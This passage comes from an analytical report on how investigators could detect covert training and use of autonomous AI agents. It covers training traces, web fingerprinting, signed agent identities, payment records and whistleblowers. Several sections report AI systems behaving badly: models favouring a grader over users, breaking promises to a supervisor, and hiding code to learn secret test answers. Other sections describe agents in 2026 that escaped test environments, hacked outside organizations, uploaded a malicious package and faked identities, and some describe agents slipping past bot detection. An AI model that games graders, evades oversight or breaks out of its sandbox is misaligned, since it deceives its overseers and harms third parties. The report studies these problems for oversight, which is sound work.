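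Smaller gains would usually escape both. The Qwen model that Mercor trained improved by 11 points, which is barely more than one standard deviation here. The investigator could retest a suspicious product on new tasks to check whether it was just lucky on the first set. Retesting would not help if the developer was just better than its competitors at permitted training.

### Traces of particular training data

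An investigator can also look for signs that a model was trained on particular material. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. The investigator could give the product the first half of a task from a vendor's private collection and check whether it completes the rest word for word, or check whether it assigns higher probability to the original wording than to a paraphrase. Scher cites a 2023 proposal by Choi and colleagues for verifying which data a developer used, but says such methods need more research before inspectors can rely on them.

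These tests probably work less well for detecting agentic training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from its own attempts, and outsiders don't have those attempts to test it with. A model may also recognize a task because someone posted it online.

Access to a model's internals would help show how it was trained. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that extra training on a narrow subject changes a model's internal activity strongly enough to reveal the subject. Training a general agent covers many subjects, so its traces could be harder to read. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding that a small part of the change in a model's weights during reinforcement learning accounts for almost all of its improvement in reasoning. An inspector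 would need the weights from before and after training to look for that pattern, and finding it would not show whether the training was permitted.

Other traces come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student may repeat the teacher's common phrases and unusual mistakes, or call itself by the teacher's name. These traces matter because the coding firm could train its model on recordings of someone else's agent at work, without buying any environments.

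But matching a student to its teacher can go wrong. Researchers have found that students can pick up a teacher's preferences even from data that seems unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's preference for red and scarlet eventually grew more than its preference for vermilion. An investigator who compared favorite colors would pick the wrong teacher. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that preferences can also pass through the scores one model gives another. A resemblance could therefore mean that the developer used the other model only as a grader, without copying its text.

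A third kind of trace is familiarity with a tool format. An agent acts by writing commands, and the software that runs it, called a harness, sets their names and layout. A model trained with one layout will probably make fewer mistakes with it. The investigator could test the assistant on the same tasks in two layouts, the one it officially supports and one from a harness that the firm never declared using. Unexpected skill with the undeclared layout would be suspicious if the layout were private, but a model could have learned a popular one from public code and manuals. Nobody seems to have measured how reliable this test would be.

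### Behavior aimed at a grader

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen habits that no grader checks for, if they tend to accompany success. Suppose a model opens the test file first in half of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 40% of the time and the others 10%, so the average score is 0.25. Under the credit formula given earlier, attempts that open the file first receive an average of +0.15 and the rest receive −0.15, so training makes the habit more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirmed this pattern in a simple simulated model, where traits became more common when they were positively correlated with reward and less common when the correlation was negative.

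One such habit is reward-seeking, which means doing what the grader seems to reward instead of what users or developers want. It is hard to observe because graders usually reward what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish reward-seeking from doing what the developer wants.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate:

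grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader over users. The documents have to describe a conflict, because a model given only the grader's preference might act as if users shared it. To check the method, the researchers built three models, each to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations the model built to please users slightly favored the grader.

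Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers found even larger gaps in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests.

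| Model | What the test measured | Earlier or unmodified version | Later or cheating version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Broken promises | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | Coding style | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Coding style | 2 points | 15 points |

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. A small gap is also ambiguous, since the model may not have absorbed the documents. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a repeat of the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, and an agent trained with it could lack this trace.

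Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. With 100 equally common environments, a strategy that works in only one gets about 1% of the practice, while guessing what the grader will reward can work in all of them. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough.

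A general agent needs varied practice, so an investigator might take strong reward-seeking as a sign of agentic training. This is an inference from the research, and neither Højmark's nor van der Weij's team reported it as a finding. The inference is weak in the coding firm's case because Redwood's models learned to cheat from coding tasks with automatic tests, which the firm can legally use to train its assistant.

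The experiment also requires permission to train copies of the model, which ordinary customers may not have. They could still notice cruder signs, such as a product searching for a grading script that nobody had mentioned. The o3 versions did this in up to a third of attempts on some evaluations. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding by the testing organization METR that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial answers to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

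### Other explanations for a high score

Long tasks magnify small improvements, so a big jump in score doesn't require a big change in training. If a product must get every step right and its errors are independent:

chance of finishing = (chance of getting one step right)^(number of steps)

A product that is 98% reliable at each step finishes 36% of 50-step tasks, while one that is 99% reliable finishes 61%. The coding firm could therefore claim that its whole 20-point gain came from its assistant making half as many mistakes at each step.

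A coding assistant may improve because of better data rather than agentic training. If the firm removed faulty code from its training examples, the assistant might make fewer errors in every task, long or short. An investigator could check whether it improved on short tasks as well, but agentic training would probably improve those too, so the check may not show which one caused the improvement.

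Software around the model could have the same effect. A harness that puts the model in a loop, runs the tests after every change and sends back the errors will catch many mistakes without any new training. An investigator could rule this out by running the firm's model and its competitors' models in the same plain harness, but only if the firm sells access to the model itself. Even if the harness explains the gain, the firm may have broken the rules, because a tool that runs in a loop without human approval can be an agent.

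Copying from another developer's model could explain why the firm bought no environments, but a model that has learned to imitate an agent may well be an agent itself. If the firm says it used more computing, that explanation is easier to check, at least in principle, because the investigator can compare it with the firm's chip accounts.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows how difficult it can be to choose between explanations, since an outsider could find a large jump or none at all depending on the comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on an index that combines many tests. That is 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its Flash series, but only 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

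Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall speedup in AI research and development, although AI had automated some parts of it.

Statements by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also make the computing explanation plausible. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) quotes him describing "our most ambitious pre-training run yet" in remarks about Gemini 4. According to *谷歌CEO最新访谈* (龙), he has also said that Google's cloud business gives up short-term revenue so that the company's own AI developers get enough computing. Neither statement shows how much computing went into training Argon or how much it added to the score.

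The other explanations are hard to exclude. Dias cites a Bloomberg report that Google had tried to fix an earlier model's coding, that of Gemini 3.5 Pro, by changing its training data, with disappointing results. This is only weak evidence against the explanation that Argon had better data, because Google may have found better data for Argon. Argon also wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so part of its score may come from working longer on each task.

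Then in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report, and test scores can't show which account is closer to the truth. Google develops agents openly and had no secret agent program to hide. A firm that did have one could also attribute its gains to more computing, and investigators would have to go back to counting its chips.

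### Models that outsiders can't fully test

Product tests can't find a model that its developer keeps to itself. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's Argon model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, when only selected users could try it, and announced general access 13 days later. The coding firm could withhold its agent from the public indefinitely. Scher suggests giving authorities access to models before release, but acknowledges that testing can't work if development is entirely secret. Other companies' servers might still record the agent if the firm sent it onto the web.

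A released version can also do less than the original. The firm could sell a smaller model, limit it to ten steps or train it to ask for approval after every change. An investigator with enough access could remove the step limit, or give the model a little extra training to see whether it quickly starts finishing long projects. If it did, that would suggest the ability was already there, but a failure might only mean that the investigator used the wrong training. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score is weak evidence that a firm has followed the rules.

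## Traces left by agents in use on the web and in payment systems

A firm that never sells its agent may still send it onto the internet, where other people's computers record what it does. Suppose the coding firm tests whether its secret agent can finish a whole project by telling it to build and launch a small online shop. The agent reads documentation, registers an email address, rents a server, pays for it and uploads the code. Several organizations then each have a record of part of the job.

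| Step | Who has the record | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reading websites | Site owners, and security companies such as Cloudflare | Internet address, browser details, timing of clicks |
| Opening accounts | Email, telephone and hosting companies | Name, contact details, how the visitor filled in the form |
| Publishing code | Code-hosting sites such as GitHub | Author, time and content of each change |
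| Renting a server | The hosting company | Customer, server address, hours of use |
| Paying | Banks and card networks | Payer, payee, amount, time |

An innocent customer could create all of these records, including code. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering* (2025), Li, Zhang and Hassan collected about 456,000 proposed code changes by five commercial agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They could find so many because these products usually label their work, for instance with a standard account name. If the coding firm left off the label, its agent's code would look like the work of a programmer or of a legal agent whose user had removed the label.

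### Telling an agent from a person

A website can tell from a visitor's internet address which network the visit came from. When a browser sets up an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and the list differs between programs. Scripts on the page can read the screen size, fonts and number of processor cores, and record typing, scrolling and mouse movements. A combination of these details distinctive enough to identify the software is called a fingerprint.

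Two studies tested these methods on decoy websites. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) compared the fingerprints of 12 automated tools, six of them AI agents, with those of ordinary browsers. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, and 546 sessions from 56 students doing the same tasks. Both teams trained software to identify which tool made each visit, or whether a person did.

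| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Wang and colleagues (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | 0.596 | Not tested |
| Encryption methods | 0.454 | Not tested |
| Browser details | 0.931 | 0.822 |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movements | Not tested | 0.999 |
| Everything the study collected | 0.993 | 1.000 |

(The F1 score combines how many cases the software finds with how often its identifications are right. A perfect score is 1.)

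The agents could be distinguished from people by how they entered text. Some pasted whole answers into a form. The agent Manus typed, but averaged only 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. People typed far more slowly and with much less regular timing.

Attempts to disguise agents often made them easier to detect. Fayolle and colleagues found that the tool Crawl4AI reported an old browser version in one place, while a script on the page could still read the real one. Agents that ran on a user's own computer were harder to recognize than those in the cloud because they shared the user's network and browser.

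Detectors would probably do worse on a real website than in these studies. Fayolle and colleagues used their own machines for the human visits, so their study provides little evidence about false alarms among the public. Wang and colleagues kept a fifth of their data for testing, which would include about 109 human sessions. Their best classifier made no mistakes on these, but with so few sessions, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.7% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a site with a million human visits a day would wrongly flag 27,000 of them.

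Existing defenses also do worse than the researchers' classifiers. Cloudflare's bot detection detected only one of the seven agents in Wang's study. Two agents in the other study, OpenClaw and Claude's browser extension, got past every defense on the decoy sites. Cloudflare is still well placed to collect this kind of evidence, because 22.7% of websites used its services in May 2026.

### Recognizing the software or the model

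Most of these fingerprints come from the software around a model. When Fayolle and colleagues swapped the model inside a tool, the encryption fingerprint barely changed. The coding firm could therefore put its secret model into a popular open-source browsing tool, and a website would recognize the tool.

*Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes between models running in the same browser software, based on the actions they choose. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines the timing of traffic with connection and browser details to attribute visits to particular kinds of agent. But a classifier can identify a model only if it has examples of that model's behavior, and outsiders have none from a secret model. At best, it could flag a visitor that matched none of its examples, but a startup's new model or a familiar model with unusual instructions might not match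 any either.

### Decoy servers for intruders

Decoys can also attract agents that break into computers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up servers that looked easy to attack. They planted instructions on the servers that a language model might follow but a simple script would ignore. They used response times to distinguish AI agents from people, who take longer to read and type.

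In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible AI agents, roughly one per million attempts. The researchers didn't know how many agents had attacked without taking the bait, so they couldn't calculate a detection rate. The count is also outdated because agents have since become far better at attacking servers. A decoy could give early warning if a covert program's agent started attacking strangers' servers, but the coding firm's agent would have no reason to visit one while building a shop.

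### Signed identities

A website could learn more if legal agents identified themselves in a way that others can't copy. Agents can already state a name, but any program can give a false one. A newer system, Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures:

1. The company running the agent creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign part of each request.
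3. The website uses the public key to check the signature.

ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests. Wang and colleagues point out that signing is voluntary, so malicious operators can leave the signature off, and many honest ones haven't adopted it.

Signatures become more useful for finding covert agents as more legal agents adopt them. Suppose a website can recognize every agent, and each day it receives 10,000 visits from legal agents and ten from covert ones that don't sign. If 70% of the legal visits carry signatures, 3,010 unsigned visits are left, and one in 301 is covert. If 99% carry them, 110 unsigned visits are left, and one in 11 is covert.

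Keys would help enforce a ban only if a regulator linked each one to a register of permitted agents. An undeclared agent would then have to operate without a credential or misuse one. Websites could refuse agents without credentials, or at least report them. If an agent used a stolen key, the key's owner could compare its own logs with websites' records of visits and find requests it never made.

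The coding firm could get around this by signing its secret agent's requests with the key for its licensed assistant. Websites would accept the signature because it would be genuine. To detect this, an inspector would have to compare the signed traffic with the assistant's declared use, and might notice, for example, that an assistant declared as a tool for repairing functions had been renting servers. The firm could also have its agent pass for a person, which the Cloudflare result suggests would often work.

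### Agent payments

Card networks have built similar schemes for shopping. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens that stand in for a customer's card number and can limit how the agent spends. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its messages to a shop so the shop can check them against a published key.

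Both schemes give the networks a record of declared agents and their purchases. An undeclared agent could still enter an ordinary card number, as a person would. If the shop recognized the typing as automated, the combination of automated typing and an ordinary card payment would be better evidence than either alone. However, many people let a lawful AI agent fill in their card details, and their purchases would show the same combination.

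Both schemes were designed to prevent fraud. A valid token shows that a customer authorized an agent to spend money, but not who trained the model or whether a regulator knows about it.

### Reports of suspicious payments

Banks also look for suspicious payments. In the United States, they generally have to report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, within 30 days of detecting it, or 60 days if they can't identify a suspect. The reports are confidential, so researchers and journalists can't search them, but investigators can.

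Banks' reports of suspicious activity could reveal an account opened with forged documents, or a company with no visible business that pays for a lot of servers. They might also connect several such companies to one owner. In November 2024, FinCEN asked banks to add a particular search term to reports of suspected fraud with AI-generated media. A government that banned agents could ask for a similar term in reports of suspected agent activity.

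Without such a request, banks would have little reason to report a covert program. An established software firm paying a cloud company looks normal, even if the bill is $24 million. An agent's own purchases may be only a few dollars. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in its 2023 fiscal year, so investigators would also need a name or a search term to start with.

An agent may not need to pay for the services it uses. Anthropic reports that during a test, a model called Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a phone number so that it could register an email address. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency, but failed and opened an account with a free email service instead. The failed attempts may still have left records at payment companies.

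### Who noticed the 2026 escapes

That test was one of several in 2026 in which agents left their test environments and entered other organizations' systems. These incidents are the best available evidence of what outsiders notice when a developer's unreleased agent reaches the internet. They were accidents, so the developers had not planned to hide the traces.

The best-documented case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents entered its systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion. On July 16, the company publicly attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Hugging Face had reconstructed the events from a log of more than 17,000 entries and reported the incident to law enforcement.

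But Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. The software around the model looked like a security research tool, and the company thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open one that anyone could download. Most of the activity actually came from a research model that OpenAI had never released and, according to OpenAI (2026), never intended to release.

OpenAI didn't recognize its own agents at first either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an internal alert led its staff to investigate a cybersecurity test, but they still didn't suspect a connection. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.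 Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. OpenAI announced the connection publicly on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) contrasts that announcement with Hugging Face's statement the week before that the model was unknown.

OpenAI had earlier signs internally. Around May 26, eight weeks before the company made the connection, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test, but staff on duty advised that it could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. So even people with access to the developer's own logs took weeks to understand what was happening.

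Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, which the company disclosed on July 30. By then, Anthropic had been in contact with two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that none of the three targets had detected the intrusions.

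The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found that one in August while collecting records for METR, which it had asked to investigate.

| Incident | When it happened | Who identified the developer's agent | Time until then | When the public learned whose agent it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | OpenAI, with evidence from Hugging Face | 9 days from the start | July 21 |
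| Anthropic, first three | The earliest in April | Anthropic, on July 24 | Three to four months for the earliest | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | Six to eight months | September 9 |

One outside system did react quickly during the Mythos 5 test. The model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic didn't discover its model's role until the July review.

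Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI both disclosed further escapes on August 5, including an agent that faked identities. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

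In each case, the public learned which developer or tester was responsible because that organization disclosed it. A firm with a covert program would have strong reason not to. Without OpenAI's disclosure, investigators might still have traced the Hugging Face intrusion to the company through the server name, but it would probably have taken longer, and a more careful developer might not have left an identifying name.

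### Legal agents and missing traces

Even a perfect agent detector would mostly find legal agents. Wang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's estimate that AI bots, including those that collect training data, accounted for 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic use agents to rent servers every day. If the coding firm's agent does the same and a website correctly identifies it as an agent, that doesn't show who trained the model or whether the developer declared it.

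The trace may still be useful to an investigator who already suspects the firm. If the firm had declared that it ran no agents, and the visits came from its own network, they would contradict the declaration. The firm could avoid this by renting a server under another name, in which case the investigator would need the hosting company's customer records.

A complete ban on agents would make the evidence much stronger, because any agent on the web would then be a violation or a leftover from before the ban. Under a rule like Aguirre's, which would allow limited personal assistants, much of today's legal agent traffic could continue.

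Agents that stay inside a developer's network may leave no outside trace. Anthropic's broader search covered about 481 million records of its models' activity and found only the four serious incidents already known, which involved seven runs. That is about one run per 69 million records, although many of the records came from work with no route to the internet. Developers also have ordinary reasons to keep agents away from outside servers. OpenAI, for example, designed its test environment to supply software packages from an internal copy, partly for reliability. If the coding firm did the same and had its agent work only on the firm's own code, no website, bank or card network would have a record of the agent.

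## Whistleblowers, defectors and reports from the public

Even if an agent never leaves its developer's network, the people who built it know that it exists. They can also tell an investigator what the work is for, which the investigator could at best infer from satellite images, power meters and invoices. For example, an engineer at a coding firm could report that the firm is training a model to run projects without approval, and could name the files that prove it.

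Scher ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways to find or deter covert AI projects, based on an informal judgment of costs and benefits. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but they are unsure how well the programs would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

People in different positions would know different things.

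| Source | What they could report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Current plans, code and test results | Risks job, shares and perhaps prosecution |
| Defecting official | The whole program, including its purpose and sites | Knowledge goes out of date after the official leaves |
| Contractor | Unusual tasks, equipment or building work | Often doesn't know the customer or the aim |
| Member of the public | Construction, noise, deliveries | Rarely knows what happens inside |

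The best-known disclosures about secret weapons programs came from a technician and two senior officials.

### Mordechai Vanunu and the Dimona reactor

Israel began building a nuclear reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, around 1958. The United States knew about it by 1960, and American scientists visited several times during the 1960s, but they never saw the underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. By 1974 the CIA had concluded that Israel had nuclear weapons. Outsiders still knew little about how many Israel had or how it made them.

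Mordechai Vanunu worked at Dimona as a technician for about nine years, until 1985. Before leaving, he smuggled in a camera and took roughly 60 photographs, some inside the underground plant. In 1986 he took his story to The Sunday Times in London.

The newspaper had published forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, so it checked Vanunu's account carefully. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, questioned Vanunu at length. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied his photographs and descriptions. Both found the evidence convincing. On October 5, 1986, 28 years after construction began, the newspaper reported that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 weapons.

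That number was less reliable than the photographs. The experts calculated it from what Vanunu said about the plant's output, and independent researchers now estimate that Israel has only around 90 warheads. An insider can correctly describe what a program does without providing a good basis for estimating its size.

Before the story appeared, an Israeli agent persuaded Vanunu to fly to Rome, where Israel's intelligence service kidnapped him. A court sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, and he spent about 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel never confirmed that it had the weapons. It had not joined the treaty that would have forbidden them, so the disclosure did not lead to inspections.

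### Vladimir Pasechnik, Ken Alibek and Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then broke it by setting up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that developed biological weapons under cover of civilian drug and vaccine work. The cover was plausible because many of the sites did make medicines, just as the coding firm does sell an assistant.

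Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. By then Biopreparat had been running for about 15 years. Pasechnik told British specialists that it was far larger than they had thought, and that its scientists were working on plague that antibiotics couldn't cure.

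The British and American governments put the allegations to Soviet leaders, who denied them but agreed to a visit. In January 1991 a joint team went to four sites. The hosts had removed or cleaned up much of the evidence and refused to answer some questions, but the visitors saw production equipment and test chambers that they did not believe were for medicines.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, was one of the officials who had organized the cover-up. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet team on a return visit to American sites and saw no sign of the weapons program that his superiors said the United States had. He emigrated to the United States in 1992 and confirmed the main points of Pasechnik's account. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, also admitted that the Soviet program had continued in breach of the treaty. Other experts have disputed some of Alibek's later claims,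 particularly about how far Soviet scientists got in combining viruses.

Investigators of Biopreparat had unusually good confirmation from two senior insiders, a site visit and eventually a confession. But the organization employed tens of thousands of people, and it had operated for 15 years before one of its leaders told the West what it was doing.

### A model of leaks

A simple formula gives the chance that at least one insider exposes a secret:

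P = 1 − exp(−Npt)

N is the number of insiders, p is the chance that a given insider exposes the project in a given year, and t is the number of years. The formula assumes that insiders decide independently and that one leak is enough.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated p, the yearly chance that any one insider leaks a secret, from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program, the Tuskegee study that withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For each, Grimes assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out. The surveillance program gave the lowest rate, about 4 leaks per million insiders per year (p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶), based on 30,000 people over six years.

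For 1,000 people over three years, Npt is 0.0123 and the chance of exposure is 1.2%. At a rate 100 times higher, Npt is 1.23 and the chance is 71%. The two rates also give very different chances of exposure for smaller projects, such as one with the coding firm's 40 engineers, or with the ten it would need if AI systems did most of the work.

| Insiders | Years | Chance of exposure at Grimes's lowest rate | At 100 times that rate |
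|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.4% | 34% |
| 40 | 1 | 0.016% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.004% | 0.4% |

A program of 1,000 people would take 169 years to reach an even chance of exposure at the lowest rate, and 1.7 years at the higher rate. The higher rate is a little above Grimes's highest estimate, which came from the FBI case and was 60 times his lowest.

Grimes's own formula uses 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, instead of Np. This makes no visible difference at the lowest rate but reduces the 71% to 63%.

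Within days of publication, a reader pointed out a more serious error (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). The formula was wrong when the number of insiders changes over time, for example because they die. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*. The error did not affect the results for a constant number of insiders, including those in the table.

The estimated rates can be unreliable even if the mathematics is correct. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that had come out. Nobody can count the secrets that are still kept, but including them would lower the estimated rate. Hagen also argues that Grimes's three cases are too different from one another to represent secrets in general. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, published their results in medical journals.

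Another of Hagen's objections is a reason to think the rate is too low. Grimes counted every employee of the National Security Agency as an insider, although far fewer can have known about the program. He did this deliberately, to give the secret-keepers the benefit of the doubt. Anyone using the rate must therefore decide whom to count. The Sunday Times reported that Dimona had about 2,700 workers, of whom about 150 could enter the underground plant. Over 28 years, Grimes's lowest rate gives a 27% chance of exposure for the larger group and 1.7% for the smaller one, to which Vanunu belonged.

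Hagen also discusses a criticism by the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that the people who exposed Grimes's three cases were not conspirators but had come across the wrongdoing at work. Hagen replies that they were still insiders in the institutions concerned, which seems right for detection. A network engineer at the coding firm who has no part in the secret project might notice it and be more willing than its builders to report it.

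Finally, a leak exposes nothing if nobody acts on it. The FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to superiors about the faulty forensic work before the scandal became public. So the model is most useful for showing how much depends on p, which governments can try to raise by making reporting safer and more rewarding.

### Protection and rewards for employees

An AI researcher can lose a great deal by speaking up. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, putting nearly $2 million of shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the law would have given Kokotajlo little help. US law generally protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of lawbreaking, and developing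 an agent isn't illegal.

California's SB 53 goes further by forbidding developers of the most capable models to punish employees who warn the authorities, or managers with power to investigate, about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the act protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, which excludes many engineers. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, the risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer's report that the coding firm's assistant could now run projects alone would probably not meet that standard.

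Several federal proposals set a lower threshold for protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical rules to the annual defense bill and extending them to contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August 2026.

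Congress has also been considering whether to override state laws. A House draft from June would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). But by December, the three most serious bills on advanced AI all left stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which could at least give insiders an obvious place to report.

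European Union rules cover more people. A 2019 directive protects employees, former employees, contractors and suppliers' staff who report breaches of certain EU laws, as long as they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. Someone at a company that sells training tasks could therefore be protected when reporting a customer. But if the act's research exclusion covers an unreleased agent, there may be no breach to report.

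A ban on agents would partly solve this problem in both places, because reporting a secret agent program would then mean reporting a violation of the law. But it would not replace the informant's income. To do that, Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects from a successful case and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

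An informant who lost $2 million in shares would break even on a penalty of $20 million if the reward were 10% of the penalty, or about $7 million if it were 30%. If the informant expected a one-in-four chance of success, the penalty would have to be four times as large. Such rewards could encourage reports about a rich company, but a small firm might be unable to pay a large enough fine, and a government would be unlikely to fine itself for its own secret program.

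### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a company is punishing a whistleblower. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

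The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that they accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the organization OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and he got no further details. The letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

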